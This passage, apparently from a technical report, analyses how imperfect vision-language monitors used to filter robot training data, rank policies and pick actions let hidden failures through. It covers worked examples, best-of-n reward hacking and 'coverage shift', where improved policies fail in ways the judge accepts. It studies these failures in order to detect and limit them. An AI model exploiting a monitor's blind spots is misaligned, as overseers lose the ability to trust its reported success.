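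Out of 100 attempts, the monitor accepts 36 successes, 2.2 obvious failures and 18 hidden failures, or 56.2 in total. Hidden failures therefore make up 18/56.2 of the training data, or 32%. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Policy | Success | Obvious failure | Hidden failure | Accepted by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36% | 44% | 20% | 56% |
| After round 1 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 93% |
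| After round 2 | 69% | under 1% | 31% | 97% |
| After round 3 | 71% | under 1% | 29% | 97% |

Success has nearly doubled, but hidden failures are more common than at the start. If the team measured progress by the monitor's acceptance rate, it would believe the policy almost always succeeds.

As with reweighting by a reward, an outcome becomes more common if the monitor accepts it at a higher rate than the policy's rollouts overall. The monitor accepts 90% of hidden failures, compared with 56% of all rollouts in the first round and 93% in the second, so the share of hidden failures rises in the first round and then starts to fall. The decline is slow because each round cuts the ratio of hidden failures to successes by only a tenth, and the share doesn't fall below its original 20% until the eighth round. If the monitor accepted all hidden failures, their share would settle at about 36%.

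*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule and explains why repeated rounds may not follow it. A monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same image will accept a given rollout every time or never. If the policy could copy rollouts perfectly, the first round would remove everything the monitor rejects and later rounds would change nothing, so hidden failures would stay at 32%. The decline in the table depends on the policy producing new variations of the hidden failure each round, a tenth of which the monitor rejects.

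### SOAR's mislabelled successes

The example's starting numbers are close to those of SOAR, a real system described in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024). SOAR ran on five small WidowX arms with almost no supervision. For the main experiments, the arms collected data in ten scenes for about 120 robot hours.

In each attempt, a vision-language model called CogVLM first determines which tasks on a prepared list are possible, and the system chooses one it has tried less often. An image-editing model then uses the instruction to generate a picture of what the scene should look like a little later. The policy has 20 timesteps to reach the state in that picture before the image-editing model generates the next one, for five pictures in total. The system keeps the rollout for training if CogVLM judges from the last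 camera frame that the robot completed the task.

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues labelled 546 of these rollouts by hand. The detector classified 78.87% of them correctly. Its recall was 1.0, meaning that it accepted every success, so all of its roughly 115 errors were failures that it accepted. Its precision was 0.63, meaning that about 37% of the rollouts it accepted were failures. These figures imply that it accepted about 311 rollouts, of which about 196 were successes. The robots had therefore succeeded in about 36% of the attempts, and the detector accepted about a third of the failures.

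Even so, average success across the ten scenes rose from 28% to 57% after retraining. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues attribute much of this to hindsight relabelling. The part of the policy that controls the arm never receives the instruction. During training, it learns the actions that led from one frame of an accepted rollout to another up to 12 steps later. If the robot reached for a drawer handle and missed, the rollout is still a correct example of how to move the gripper to where it ended up.

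Only the image-editing model connects the words "open the drawer" to a picture of an open drawer, and SOAR doesn't retrain that model. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, and the monitor accepted the rollout, the policy would learn how to reach a picture of an open upper drawer. That might waste training time on the wrong motion, but it couldn't change the picture the image-editing model produces for the middle drawer. A VLA receives the instruction directly, so the same false acceptance would pair the words "middle drawer" with the motion that opens the upper one.

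Zhou, Atreya and colleagues also trained a policy that receives the instruction directly, using the same rollouts. They compared the two on six tasks:

| Training data | SOAR's policy | Policy given the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 33% | 0% |
| Plus rollouts from the same scene | 58% | 32% |
| Plus rollouts from all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

The paper partly attributes the gap to the mislabelled failures. SOAR's policy ended up much better, but the other policy started from zero because it couldn't connect the new instructions to unfamiliar objects. Rollouts from the same scene then improved it by 32 points, compared with 25 for SOAR's policy, even though many of the labels it trained on were presumably wrong. The four-point drop after adding data from all the scenes fits the paper's explanation better, but it is small.

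Two other features probably limited the damage. The policy trained on all ten scenes drew 80% of its training samples from the original human demonstrations, so it was unlikely to reproduce the accepted mixture. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues also retrained after collecting all the data, so errors from one round couldn't influence the next.

### A scripted robot, a tray and two judges

Guan and colleagues ran the full loop in simulation in October 2026. A Franka arm had to stack a red cube on a green one or place it in a tray with a 2 cm rim. Their policy was a script rather than a neural network. The arm picked up the cube, and random draws determined whether it aimed for the goal or the table, how far off-centre it went, how high above the surface it stopped, whether it let go and how far it then retreated. At the start, the arm put the cube on the table in one attempt in ten, and it never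 let go of the cube in a fifth of the rest.

Each round consisted of 100 attempts in fresh scenes. A filter accepted some of them, and Guan and colleagues refitted the random settings to those. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to let go, the new probability was

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of relevant accepted attempts and *k* is how many of them chose yes. They then limited the result to between 2% and 98%. If all 70 accepted attempts at the goal had let go of the cube, the formula would give 71/72, or about 99%, and the limit would lower it to 98%. The script would therefore still hold on to the cube in 2% of its later attempts at the goal, even with perfect labels. For the horizontal offsets, they fitted a normal distribution to the accepted values, and for the heights they fitted a normal distribution to the logarithms. If the filter accepted nothing, the policy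 stayed the same.

The judge was one of two Qwen vision-language models, with 8 or 27 billion parameters. It judged from one final image whether the robot had completed the instruction. The image came from either a low camera in front of the scene or an oblique camera above it. Two judges, two tasks and two cameras gave eight settings, with five training runs in each. After six rounds, Guan and colleagues used the simulator's state to score 100 new attempts per run. They focused on target failures, which were mostly types of failure the judge had often accepted in earlier test images.

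In the first set of runs, filtering by the true outcome brought success to 97.0%, while filtering with the judge brought it to between 75.6% and 96.4%, depending on the setting. Seven of the eight settings had target failures that the judge was known to miss. Filtering with the judge still made these failures less common than at the start in six of those settings, by 2.2 to 14.6 percentage points, but more common in the seventh, by 7.8 points.

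Hidden failures can therefore become more common early on, as in the worked example, but this wasn't typical here. A failure type would have had to pass the judge more than half the time to become more common, because more than half of the initial attempts succeeded and the judges accepted nearly all successes in the test images. Filtering with a judge usually removed these failures less completely than filtering by the true outcome did.

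### Shuffling the judge's errors

The earlier distinction between random and repeatable errors relied mostly on evidence from language models. Guan and colleagues tested it on their scripted robot by adding a second filter, which they made by randomly shuffling the judge's verdicts after it scored a round of attempts. They shuffled the verdicts separately among the true successes and the true failures. If the judge had accepted 12 of 30 failures, all of them cubes left behind the tray, the shuffled filter would also accept 12 of the 30, but chosen at random. Shuffling keeps the number of errors in that round the same, but the errors are no longer concentrated in one kind of failure.

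They ran this comparison separately from the earlier runs. The table gives averages for the final attempts, with the largest differences in target failures first:

| Judge, task and camera | Target failures, judge | Target failures, shuffled | Success, judge | Success, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, tray, front | 15.4% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| 27B, tray, oblique | 16.0% | 10.0% | 83.4% | 88.2% |
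| 27B, stack, oblique | 5.6% | 2.0% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| 8B, stack, oblique | 5.6% | 2.4% | 85.6% | 93.8% |
| 8B, stack, front | 4.2% | 2.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| 8B, tray, oblique | 3.4% | 2.8% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| 27B, stack, front | 0.4% | 0.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 27B, tray, front | 3.2% | 3.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% |

In the first four settings, the 95% interval for the difference in target failures excludes zero. In the last four, it includes or touches zero, so there was no clear effect. With only five runs per setting, a moderate effect could have gone undetected in those four. The intervals also don't account for the eight comparisons Guan and colleagues made.

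In the worst setting, cubes were left on the table behind the tray, where the low front camera shows them poorly. In the earlier test images, the 8B judge had accepted all 17 of these failures and all 51 successes. The five runs ended with 15, 0, 10, 31 and 21 of these failures out of 100 attempts. A filter that always accepts both outcomes favours neither, so chance probably had a large influence on these results. With shuffled verdicts, four runs ended with none of these failures and the fifth with six.

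Shuffling keeps the number of errors the same only within each round. Once the two filters have accepted different attempts, the policies differ, and a policy that fails more often gives the judge more failures to accept. The final gap therefore includes the accumulated effects of errors from several rounds, so it fairly measures the harm from repeatable errors over the whole loop but not in any single round.

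The loop can also make a judge's average acceptance rate misleading. With the 27B judge, the tray and the oblique camera, target failures passed 45% as often as successes in the test images. On the starting policy's own attempts, they passed 82% as often, rising to 97% by the fifth of the six rounds. Applying the test-image acceptance rates in every round, as in the worked example, predicted 0.3% target failures at the end, compared with an actual figure of 16.0%. Some of this error was present before any filtering, because the test images didn't represent the policy's usual failures well. The later rise from 82% to 97% is consistent with the filter removing the recognisable failures within each type and leaving those that reliably pass.

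A script with a handful of adjustable settings is much simpler than a VLA, so the sizes of these effects probably won't carry over. (Guan and colleagues also recorded a judge's verdicts on a policy that learned from true outcomes, and tested safeguards such as a second camera view.)

### How much does filtering matter?

In the worked example, a filter with no errors would raise the success rate to 100% after one round. Real policies improve much less. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) tests filtered imitation on two real and five simulated tasks where success was easy to determine. The real tasks were hanging a roll of tape on a hook and fitting a nut onto a peg. For these, the detector checked the colour of a few pixels at the hook or peg and whether the gripper had opened, and its error rate was close to zero.

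A policy trained on 20 human demonstrations hung the tape in 44% of attempts. Adding 40 of its own successes raised this to 55%, but adding 320 raised it to only 46%. Adding 30 more human demonstrations instead raised it to 80%. The robot's own successes were more useful on the nut task, where they raised success from 44% to as much as 64%, while doubling the human demonstrations raised it to 53%. A second round of collection didn't improve on the first in either task. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

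Results varied more on the simulated tasks. Success at putting a soup can in a basket rose from 16.5% to 78% over three rounds. Success at fitting a square nut onto a peg fell from 44.5% to 35% over four rounds, even though the simulator supplied the success labels. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that small variations in the robot's own actions do more harm on tasks with a step that requires precision. They also point out that keeping only successes biases the training data towards situations the policy can already handle. The worked example leaves out this bias because it assumes a policy can succeed more often whatever the starting position.

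Mirchandani and colleagues first tried to fold socks. Simple rules about the sock's shape and area were wrong about 20% of the time in each direction. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled rollouts was still wrong about 15% of the time. One common failure, a sock folded into a Z, is hard to recognise without depth information. They eventually moved to rigid objects, partly because success was easier to detect. Their modest gains therefore show the limits of filtered imitation when nearly all the labels are right, but are weak evidence about tasks with many hidden failures.

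SILVR, a later system described in *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), improved more. It came from a different group than the drawer experiments. One model generates a short video of what the robot should do next, and a second translates the video into actions. After each batch of attempts, both models train on the accepted ones in simulation, but only the video model does on the real arm. The table shows average success on 12 simulated MetaWorld tasks absent from the original training data, with 30 attempts per task in each round. The last row shows an ordinary policy that imitates its own successful actions.

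| Method and filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVR, true outcome | 14.7% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| SILVR, vision-language model | 17.0% | 24.4% | 28.7% | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| Direct imitation, true outcome | 5.6% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 23.2% |

Filtering with a vision-language model produced a gain of about 21 points, compared with 30 when filtering by the true outcome. Even so, SILVR with an imperfect filter did much better than direct imitation with a perfect one. The gains also levelled off, as in the 2024 study. In a longer run with true outcomes, success reached 51.1% after five rounds and only 53.1% after nine. These averages don't show whether filtering with the vision-language model left a different mix of failures.

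Without a filter, SILVR improved only slightly in MetaWorld, but it kept improving on a real Franka arm, in tasks where it had to push a cup or open a drawer of a named colour. The real-arm version combined its video model with a much larger one, trained on internet video, that SILVR never updated. Without the larger model, the real robot struggled to improve or got worse, even when people supplied the success labels. Luo, Zeng and colleagues suggest that even failed attempts taught the smaller model how the scene looks and how objects move in it, while the larger one supplied general knowledge of motion and language. SOAR likewise doesn't depend on its own rollouts to learn what an instruction means.

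Most of the remaining failures on the real arm were attempts to push the wrong cup or open the wrong drawer. People judged success in these experiments, so the errors probably came from the planner and not from false acceptances. Therefore, without a comparison with training on the true outcome, a wrong-object failure after training does not show that a policy has exploited its monitor.

Guan and colleagues also tried one round of filtered training on a neural diffusion policy for the stacking task. An early version of the policy succeeded in 77.5% of 200 new scenes. Retraining raised this to 97.5% with true outcomes as the filter, 97.0% with the 8B judge and 93.5% with a random filter. Most of the improvement apparently didn't depend on choosing the right rollouts, perhaps because the early version would have benefited from almost any further training. This was a single run, and it barely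 tested the judge's weaknesses, because in 500 attempts the early policy had left the cube hovering only three times and behind the goal only once.

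## What happens when a monitor chooses between policies or actions?

A training run saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and a monitor can choose which one to put on the robot by scoring rollouts from each. It can also pick one of several action chunks that a policy proposes before the robot moves. Both uses favour whatever the monitor scores too highly, even though neither retrains the policy.

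### Luck and bias

Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints that all have a true success rate of 60%, and it tests each one on 50 rollouts with a perfect monitor. Some will score above 60% by chance, and the best of the 20 will score about 73% on average. The option that looks best in a noisy comparison tends to be worse than its score, an effect that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse.

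Evaluating the winner again on new rollouts removes the exaggeration. With 50 new rollouts, its expected success rate is 60%, because luck in those rollouts had no influence on the choice. The team still wouldn't know whether it had picked the best checkpoint. If one of the 20 had a true success rate of 65%, it would come first only about 15% of the time with 50 rollouts each, and about two-thirds of the time with 500.

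More rollouts don't help if the monitor is biased. Suppose policy A succeeds in 70% of attempts, and the monitor accepts all of its successes and 10% of its failures. Policy B succeeds in 62%, and the monitor accepts all of its successes and 50% of its failures, perhaps because B often fails in a way that looks like success. Their expected scores are

A: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 73%

B: 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 81%.

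The team would choose B about 83% of the time with 50 rollouts each, and about 99.9% of the time with 500. A fresh evaluation with the same monitor would favor B again, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

This monitor is right on 97% of A's rollouts and 81% of B's, an average of 89%, but it still picks the wrong policy. It would rank the two correctly if it accepted the same share of failures from both. Wan and colleagues list average accuracy and calibration as what a monitor needs for ranking, and they describe the consequence of an error as deploying the wrong checkpoint, but here high average accuracy doesn't prevent that error. Correcting both scores with a single pooled error rate still leaves B ahead. The team needs to estimate the false acceptance rate separately for each policy by checking some of its rollouts against what really happened.

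### Picking the best of n actions

In best-of-n selection, a policy proposes *n* candidate action chunks for the same observation, a verifier scores them, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. Like the earlier reweighting formula, this only shifts probability among actions the policy already produces, by an amount that can be calculated.

Give each candidate a rank *u*, the share of the policy's possible candidates that score below it. For an ordinary candidate, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, the probability at rank *u* is higher by a factor of *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected candidates gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

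KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula is in general an upper bound, because tied scores can make the divergence smaller. It gives 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.33 for 75.

This bound grows slowly, but it applies to a single decision, so a robot that replans 40 times in an episode could move up to 40 times as far from its original behaviour. Rare actions can also become much more common. Suppose 1% of a policy's proposals contain an error that the verifier scores above everything else. The robot would execute such a proposal in about 5% of decisions when choosing among 5 candidates, and in about 53% when choosing among 75.

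### What the verifiers score

In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues (*ReAP*) distinguish verifiers that score an action directly from those that first predict its consequences. Direct scoring is faster, but the score may not predict the outcome well.

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) trained a direct verifier on moments from recorded demonstrations. It had a policy propose several actions at each moment, then paired the actions and labelled the one closer to the demonstrator's as better. This produced 20 million comparisons without human labelling. A high score therefore means that an action resembles what a demonstrator would have done, which is not quite the same as leading to success.

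On the real robot, the system samples five actions from OpenVLA and fits a normal distribution to their hand movements. It draws 16 new candidates from that distribution and uses a majority vote among the original five to decide whether the gripper opens or closes. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model then scores the candidates. Each decision takes about 0.65 seconds, which may be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

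*Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes MG-Select, which chooses between candidate actions without a separate verifier. It runs the policy again with the instruction, the robot's state or both hidden, and measures how much this changes the policy's probabilities for the first few action tokens of each candidate. The robot then executes the candidate with the largest change. This favours actions that depend on the instruction, but if the policy has learned to connect "middle drawer" with the upper drawer, the wrong motion could still score highly.

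*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes its score from the policy's internal features, as SAFE does. It trains a small classifier to separate moments in successful rollouts from moments in failed ones. At most moments, such as when the arm is moving through empty space, the policy's candidate actions are nearly identical, so the choice hardly matters. DIVER therefore gives more weight in training to moments where the candidates differ, such as just before a grasp.

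### Reported gains

All three systems improved performance on real robots. With RoboMonkey, a WidowX arm succeeded in 60% of trials on four unfamiliar tasks, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so the 25-point gain has a margin of error of about 21 points. DIVER raised average success on four Franka tasks from 58.3% to 71.9%, over 96 trials per version.

MG-Select raised success from 37.5% to 47.9% on familiar real-robot tasks, but the version tested there also had extra training with some inputs hidden. On simulated pick-and-place tasks, that training alone raised success from 17.0% to 28.5%, and selection added only 2.5 points more. On two unfamiliar real tasks, selection without the extra training raised success from 53.1% to 71.9%, with 32 trials per version.

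The optimiser's curse probably inflates some of the simulated gains. Kwok and colleagues report that RoboMonkey added 9 points on SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot tasks, but they tried several sample counts and reported the best result for each task. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten longer simulated tasks, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%.

Park and colleagues also tried Robometer as an action verifier. On simulated kitchen tasks with 16 candidates, it raised success from 43.1% to 50.1%, compared with 44.1% for choosing a candidate at random and 54.7% for DIVER. Robometer needs video, so they used the simulator to generate video of where each candidate would lead. On a real robot, a world model would have to generate those videos, which would add its own errors. Robometer also took 0.743 seconds per decision, compared with 0.001 seconds for DIVER.

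### More candidates

Park and colleagues compared DIVER with four other selection methods on LIBERO-Long. The policy succeeded in 83.5% of attempts when it proposed only one action.

| Method | What a high score favours | 4 candidates | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDPE | Actions close to many other candidates | 83.5% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 82.3% |
| MG-Select | Actions that depend on the hidden inputs | 82.0% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 86.3% |
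| TACO | Familiar situations and actions | 84.2% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| SVM | Actions typical of successful rollouts | 82.8% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| DIVER | The same, with more weight on moments where candidates differ | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

DIVER improved at every step, while KDPE ended slightly below the starting policy. Most of the other changes are small enough that chance could explain them. In Jang and colleagues' own tests on 24 kitchen tasks, MG-Select rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 48.1% with four, then stayed between 46% and 49% with up to 64 candidates.

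The clearest early report of a reversal comes from *RoboMonkey*. Kwok and colleagues compared their verifier with V-GPS, which scores actions by an estimate of future reward learned from recordings. Measured by distance from the demonstrator's action, V-GPS's choices got worse beyond 8 candidates, while RoboMonkey's kept improving up to 64. This measure favours RoboMonkey, because its verifier learned to predict closeness to the demonstrator. But V-GPS also did slightly worse than OpenVLA alone on the real robot, succeeding 30% of the time.

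### When the verifier's predictions are wrong

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of verifier errors in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Their verifier simulates the next five steps of each candidate and scores it for progress and safety. They introduced three kinds of error into this simulation: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responds too weakly to commands, and one that responds too strongly. The robot always acted in the correct simulator.

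In 60 test cases, the robot had to complete a task without breaking safety constraints, such as avoiding contact with a simulated human hand. With an exact verifier, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. Nearly all of the gain in safe completion came with the first five candidates. With the faulty verifiers, safe completion reached 47.0% on average, and violations fell only to 9.1%. Selection still helped on average, but the verifiers' errors eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

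Results did get worse on some groups of tasks as the number of candidates grew. On the hardest tasks involving people, with the arm that responds too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. With more repetitions, it fell from 77% to 64%. Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, so they show that reversals can happen, but not how common they are. The verifier's score also fell in this group, so the usual warning sign, a rising score with falling performance, was absent. That sign appeared faintly in a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with position errors, where the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202 between 30 and 75 candidates while the correct score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion dropped from 16 to 10 of 50 episodes.

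Khattar and colleagues also counted unsafe actions that the verifier had predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, these rose from 17 to 50 with one kind of faulty arm and from 16 to 42 with the other. For position errors, they applied a stricter rule to a fixed set of saved decisions, rejecting every candidate that the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 to 161. Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions in which none of the first five candidates looked safe, because the count at five candidates leaves those out. Even so, a filter based on the verifier's own predictions can't remove actions that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe.

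One remedy is to favor high-scoring candidates without always taking the top one. Khattar and colleagues selected each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(β × score / typical spread of scores), so a larger β favors the top candidate more strongly. The best β raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the arm that responds too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the arm that responds too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with position errors only. They tried four values of β on the same cases, so the best result may again be partly luck.

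Both larger figures are above the 49.8% that the exact verifier reached by always taking the top candidate. Chance could explain that too. Another possible explanation is that predicting the next five steps exactly doesn't guarantee a good choice for the whole task.

Changing the relative weight of safety and progress was less reliable. It helped on the hard tasks involving people, but for the arm that responds too weakly, it lowered safe completion on held-out cases from 54.2% to 48.8%. For position errors, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero.

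These experiments used artificial errors and no physical robot. Khattar and colleagues cite work by Bakshi and Bose in which the errors were learned. In that work, best-of-n selection on a reward learned from human preferences could do worse than taking a single action. Wan and colleagues' view that errors average out in ranking seems reasonable when a monitor ranks a few candidates, but less so when it ranks 75 at every decision.

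### Automatic rankings of whole policies

Several systems rank policies without a person judging every rollout. The table draws on the audit by Wan and colleagues. The human reference is RoboArena, where people compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which.

| System | Where the policies run | Judge | Reported scale | Judge's error measured on the kind of rollout it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
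| RoboArena | Real robots | People | Over 600 paired episodes | Yes |
| AutoEval | Real robots | Learned classifier | 24 hours unattended | Yes |
| WorldEval | World model | Vision-language model | Four policies | No |
| WorldGym | World model | Vision-language model | Policies of several sizes and versions | No |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | World model | Learned verifier | Six tasks, 20 real episodes each | Yes |

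The audit doesn't report how well these rankings correlate with real-world results, and a correlation over a few policies would be weak evidence anyway. With four policies, a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of being completely correct, and a correlation between automatic and real success rates must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

A monitor's scores can correlate strongly with true success rates and still rank the wrong policy first. If we add two weaker policies to the earlier example, with success rates of 20% and 40%, and the monitor accepts 10% of their failures, the four true rates are 20%, 40%, 62% (B) and 70% (A). The monitor's scores are 28%, 46%, 81% and 73%. The correlation is 0.96, but the monitor still puts B ahead of A. A team choosing between late checkpoints from one training run mostly needs the top of the ranking to be right, and policies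 with widely spaced success rates are a poor test of that.

The policies in these rankings probably hadn't trained on the judge that ranked them. According to Wan and colleagues, every agreement rate in their survey comes from candidates produced without searching for high scores. Their literature search ended in early July 2026, so later work may differ.

The drawer experiments suggest that a team using the same judge to train and rank policies could choose the worse ones. The policies trained on Robometer ended with 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures, compared with 31% and 16% for those trained on true completion. In the restricted set-up reported earlier, Robometer's success test accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. At those rates, it would accept about 42% of the first group's attempts and 37% of the second's, counting only these two outcomes. Accepting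 some of the other failures at an equal rate for both groups wouldn't change the order. Robometer would therefore rank the policies trained on its own score first, although they succeed less often. This estimate is rough because the policies behaved differently in the restricted set-up.

Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, a method that corrects an automatic evaluation with a small number of real trials. It runs the policy both in simulation and on the robot, then shifts the simulated success rate by the average difference between the real and simulated results. It could also correct the scores of A and B if the team ran real trials of both. Wan and colleagues note that the team would have to repeat those trials after retraining a policy, because the old correction may no longer apply.

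## Does a monitor still catch the failures of an improved policy?

A monitor can miss a larger share of a policy's remaining failures after the policy improves, even if the monitor wasn't used to train it. The monitor's output for a given image is the same as before, but the policy now fails in different ways, some of which are harder to recognise. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift, and measured it on the scripted robot and tray from their filtering experiments.

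For any kind of failure,

accepted failures per attempt = failure rate × share of failures accepted.

Suppose a policy fails in 20% of attempts and the monitor accepts 30% of those failures. Undetected failures then make up 6% of attempts. If training cuts the failure rate to 4% and the monitor accepts half of the remaining failures, undetected failures drop to 2% of attempts, even though the monitor now catches a smaller share of failures.

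### Training on true outcomes only

The task was again to put a cube in the tray, and the judge was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with the low front camera. Guan and colleagues focused on hovers, in which the gripper still holds the cube and the cube's underside is more than 6 mm above the tray floor.

The experiment compared three versions of the policy, each with 20 random seeds. The untrained version kept its original settings. The refit-only version adjusted its settings after every round of 100 attempts to match all of those attempts, including failures. The truth-filtered version adjusted its settings to match only the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. The judge scored every attempt, but its verdicts did not affect any version. The table averages results over the five rounds after the first adjustment, or 500 attempts per seed for each version.

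| Measure | Untrained | Refit-only | Truth-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, of all attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Truth-filtered training made hovers about nine times rarer than in the untrained version, but the judge accepted a larger share of those that remained. That share rose by a factor of 1.6, or 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). Accepted hovers therefore became almost six times rarer.

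Whether this matters depends on how a team uses the monitor. If the judge accepts every true success, as it did in 51 out of 51 earlier test images, then hovers make up about 7% of the untrained policy's accepted attempts and about 1% of the truth-filtered policy's, counting only successes and hovers, so a "success" verdict has become more trustworthy. But a team that wants an alarm whenever the robot fails to let go of the cube would now miss half of those failures.

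### Below the rim

The tray's rim is 20 mm above its floor. The low front camera can see the gap under the cube when the gripper holds the cube above the rim, but the front wall can hide the gap when the cube's underside is lower. The cube is 40 mm tall, so only about its top half shows above the rim when it rests on the floor. Holding it 10 mm off the floor makes slightly more of it visible.

Guan and colleagues tested this explanation with a separate probe. In each of 40 scenes, the robot held the cube at two heights above the rim and two below it, once centred and once 1.5 cm off-centre at each height. The judge accepted 148 of the 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it.

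They also gave the judge images of the same hovers from other cameras. It accepted none from the overhead camera. From the side camera, it accepted 16 of the hovers below the rim and none above it. From the oblique camera, it accepted all 160 below the rim and 85 above it. So whether the judge catches a hover depends on the camera as well as on how the robot fails.

The judge rejected all 32 hovers in the original test images, but none of those hovers were below the rim. Guan and colleagues classified this combination of judge, task and camera as having no blind spot. When they later used the judge to filter training data in the same setting, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted. A test set can therefore include the right kind of failure but omit the versions that the monitor wrongly accepts.

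The change in height can explain nearly all of the rise in the share of hovers the judge accepted. Across the untrained version's pooled attempts, the judge accepted 86% of hovers below the rim and 6% of those above it. At those rates, it would accept 48% of the truth-filtered version's hovers, given their mix of heights, and it actually accepted 49%. This calculation divides hovers into only two groups, so it can't rule out smaller differences within each group, and it doesn't show what the judge relies on in the image.

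### Why the remaining hovers were lower

Truth-filtered training affected how the robot hovered even though it never used a hover as an example, probably because the script uses the same setting for stopping height whether or not the gripper lets go. A separate setting controls how often the gripper lets go, and training on successes raised that probability to its 98% limit. If training also lowered the stopping height, the gripper would stop lower in the remaining 2% of attempts at the tray too, when it keeps hold of the cube.

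A little over half of the shift didn't depend on selecting successes. In the refit-only version, adjusting the settings to match all attempts raised the share of hovers accepted by 10.3 points. Selecting true successes added another 8.6 points (interval 1.4 to 15.8). Refitting alone changes the policy because the original heights were spread evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the refitted script draws them from a skewed distribution that favours lower values. Guan and colleagues calculate that an ideal fit would by itself raise the share of commanded heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41%. Repeated fitting to small samples can shift the heights further.

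The experiment therefore clearly shows that coverage shift can happen, but it is a poor guide to the usual size of the shift. Guan and colleagues established the effect with only one judge, one task and one camera. They revised the analysis after seeing earlier results and reused the earlier seed numbers, so they don't count it as independent confirmation. They also haven't tested whether the effect disappears when the script has separate height settings for letting go and holding on, or when it has no 98% limit. A neural policy might not link the two behaviours in this way.

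### Other policies and other monitors

The drawer experiments suggest that a neural policy's mix of failures can also change when no monitor is used in training. Across eight runs that Luo and colleagues rewarded for true completion, wrong-object failures, in which the policy opened the wrong drawer, changed by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Other failures fell from 68.7% to 52.3% of attempts, so the wrong-object share of all failures rose from 17% to about 23%. Robometer scores wrong-object failures much higher than the others, so if its average score for each kind stayed the same, its average score across all failures would move slightly closer to that of a success.

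A change of policy can also cause false alarms. *Foresight* (2026) tested a robot failure detector on policies it wasn't trained on. On a real arm, a detector trained on rollouts from π0.5 had an AUROC of 94% on rollouts from ACT, another learned policy. A detector trained on ACT and tested on π0.5 reached only 56%, little better than guessing. *Foresight* suggests this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from its mistakes, and a detector trained only on ACT may classify a recovery as a failure. The test compared different policies rather than one policy before and after training, but a policy that learns to recover during training could cause the same problem.

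Evidence from language models also suggests that stronger systems make errors that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions and judge one another's answers. One 72-billion-parameter judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers to mathematics problems from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all the judges and in two other subject areas. Stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and more often followed an early mistake through to a consistent but wrong answer.

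A robot that completes every step except letting go is a loosely similar physical case. The language-model comparison also uses separate models, so it doesn't show how detection changes as one model trains.

### Telling coverage shift from exploitation

A rising miss rate is weak evidence that a policy has exploited its monitor, because the same rise can happen when the monitor's verdicts have no effect on training.

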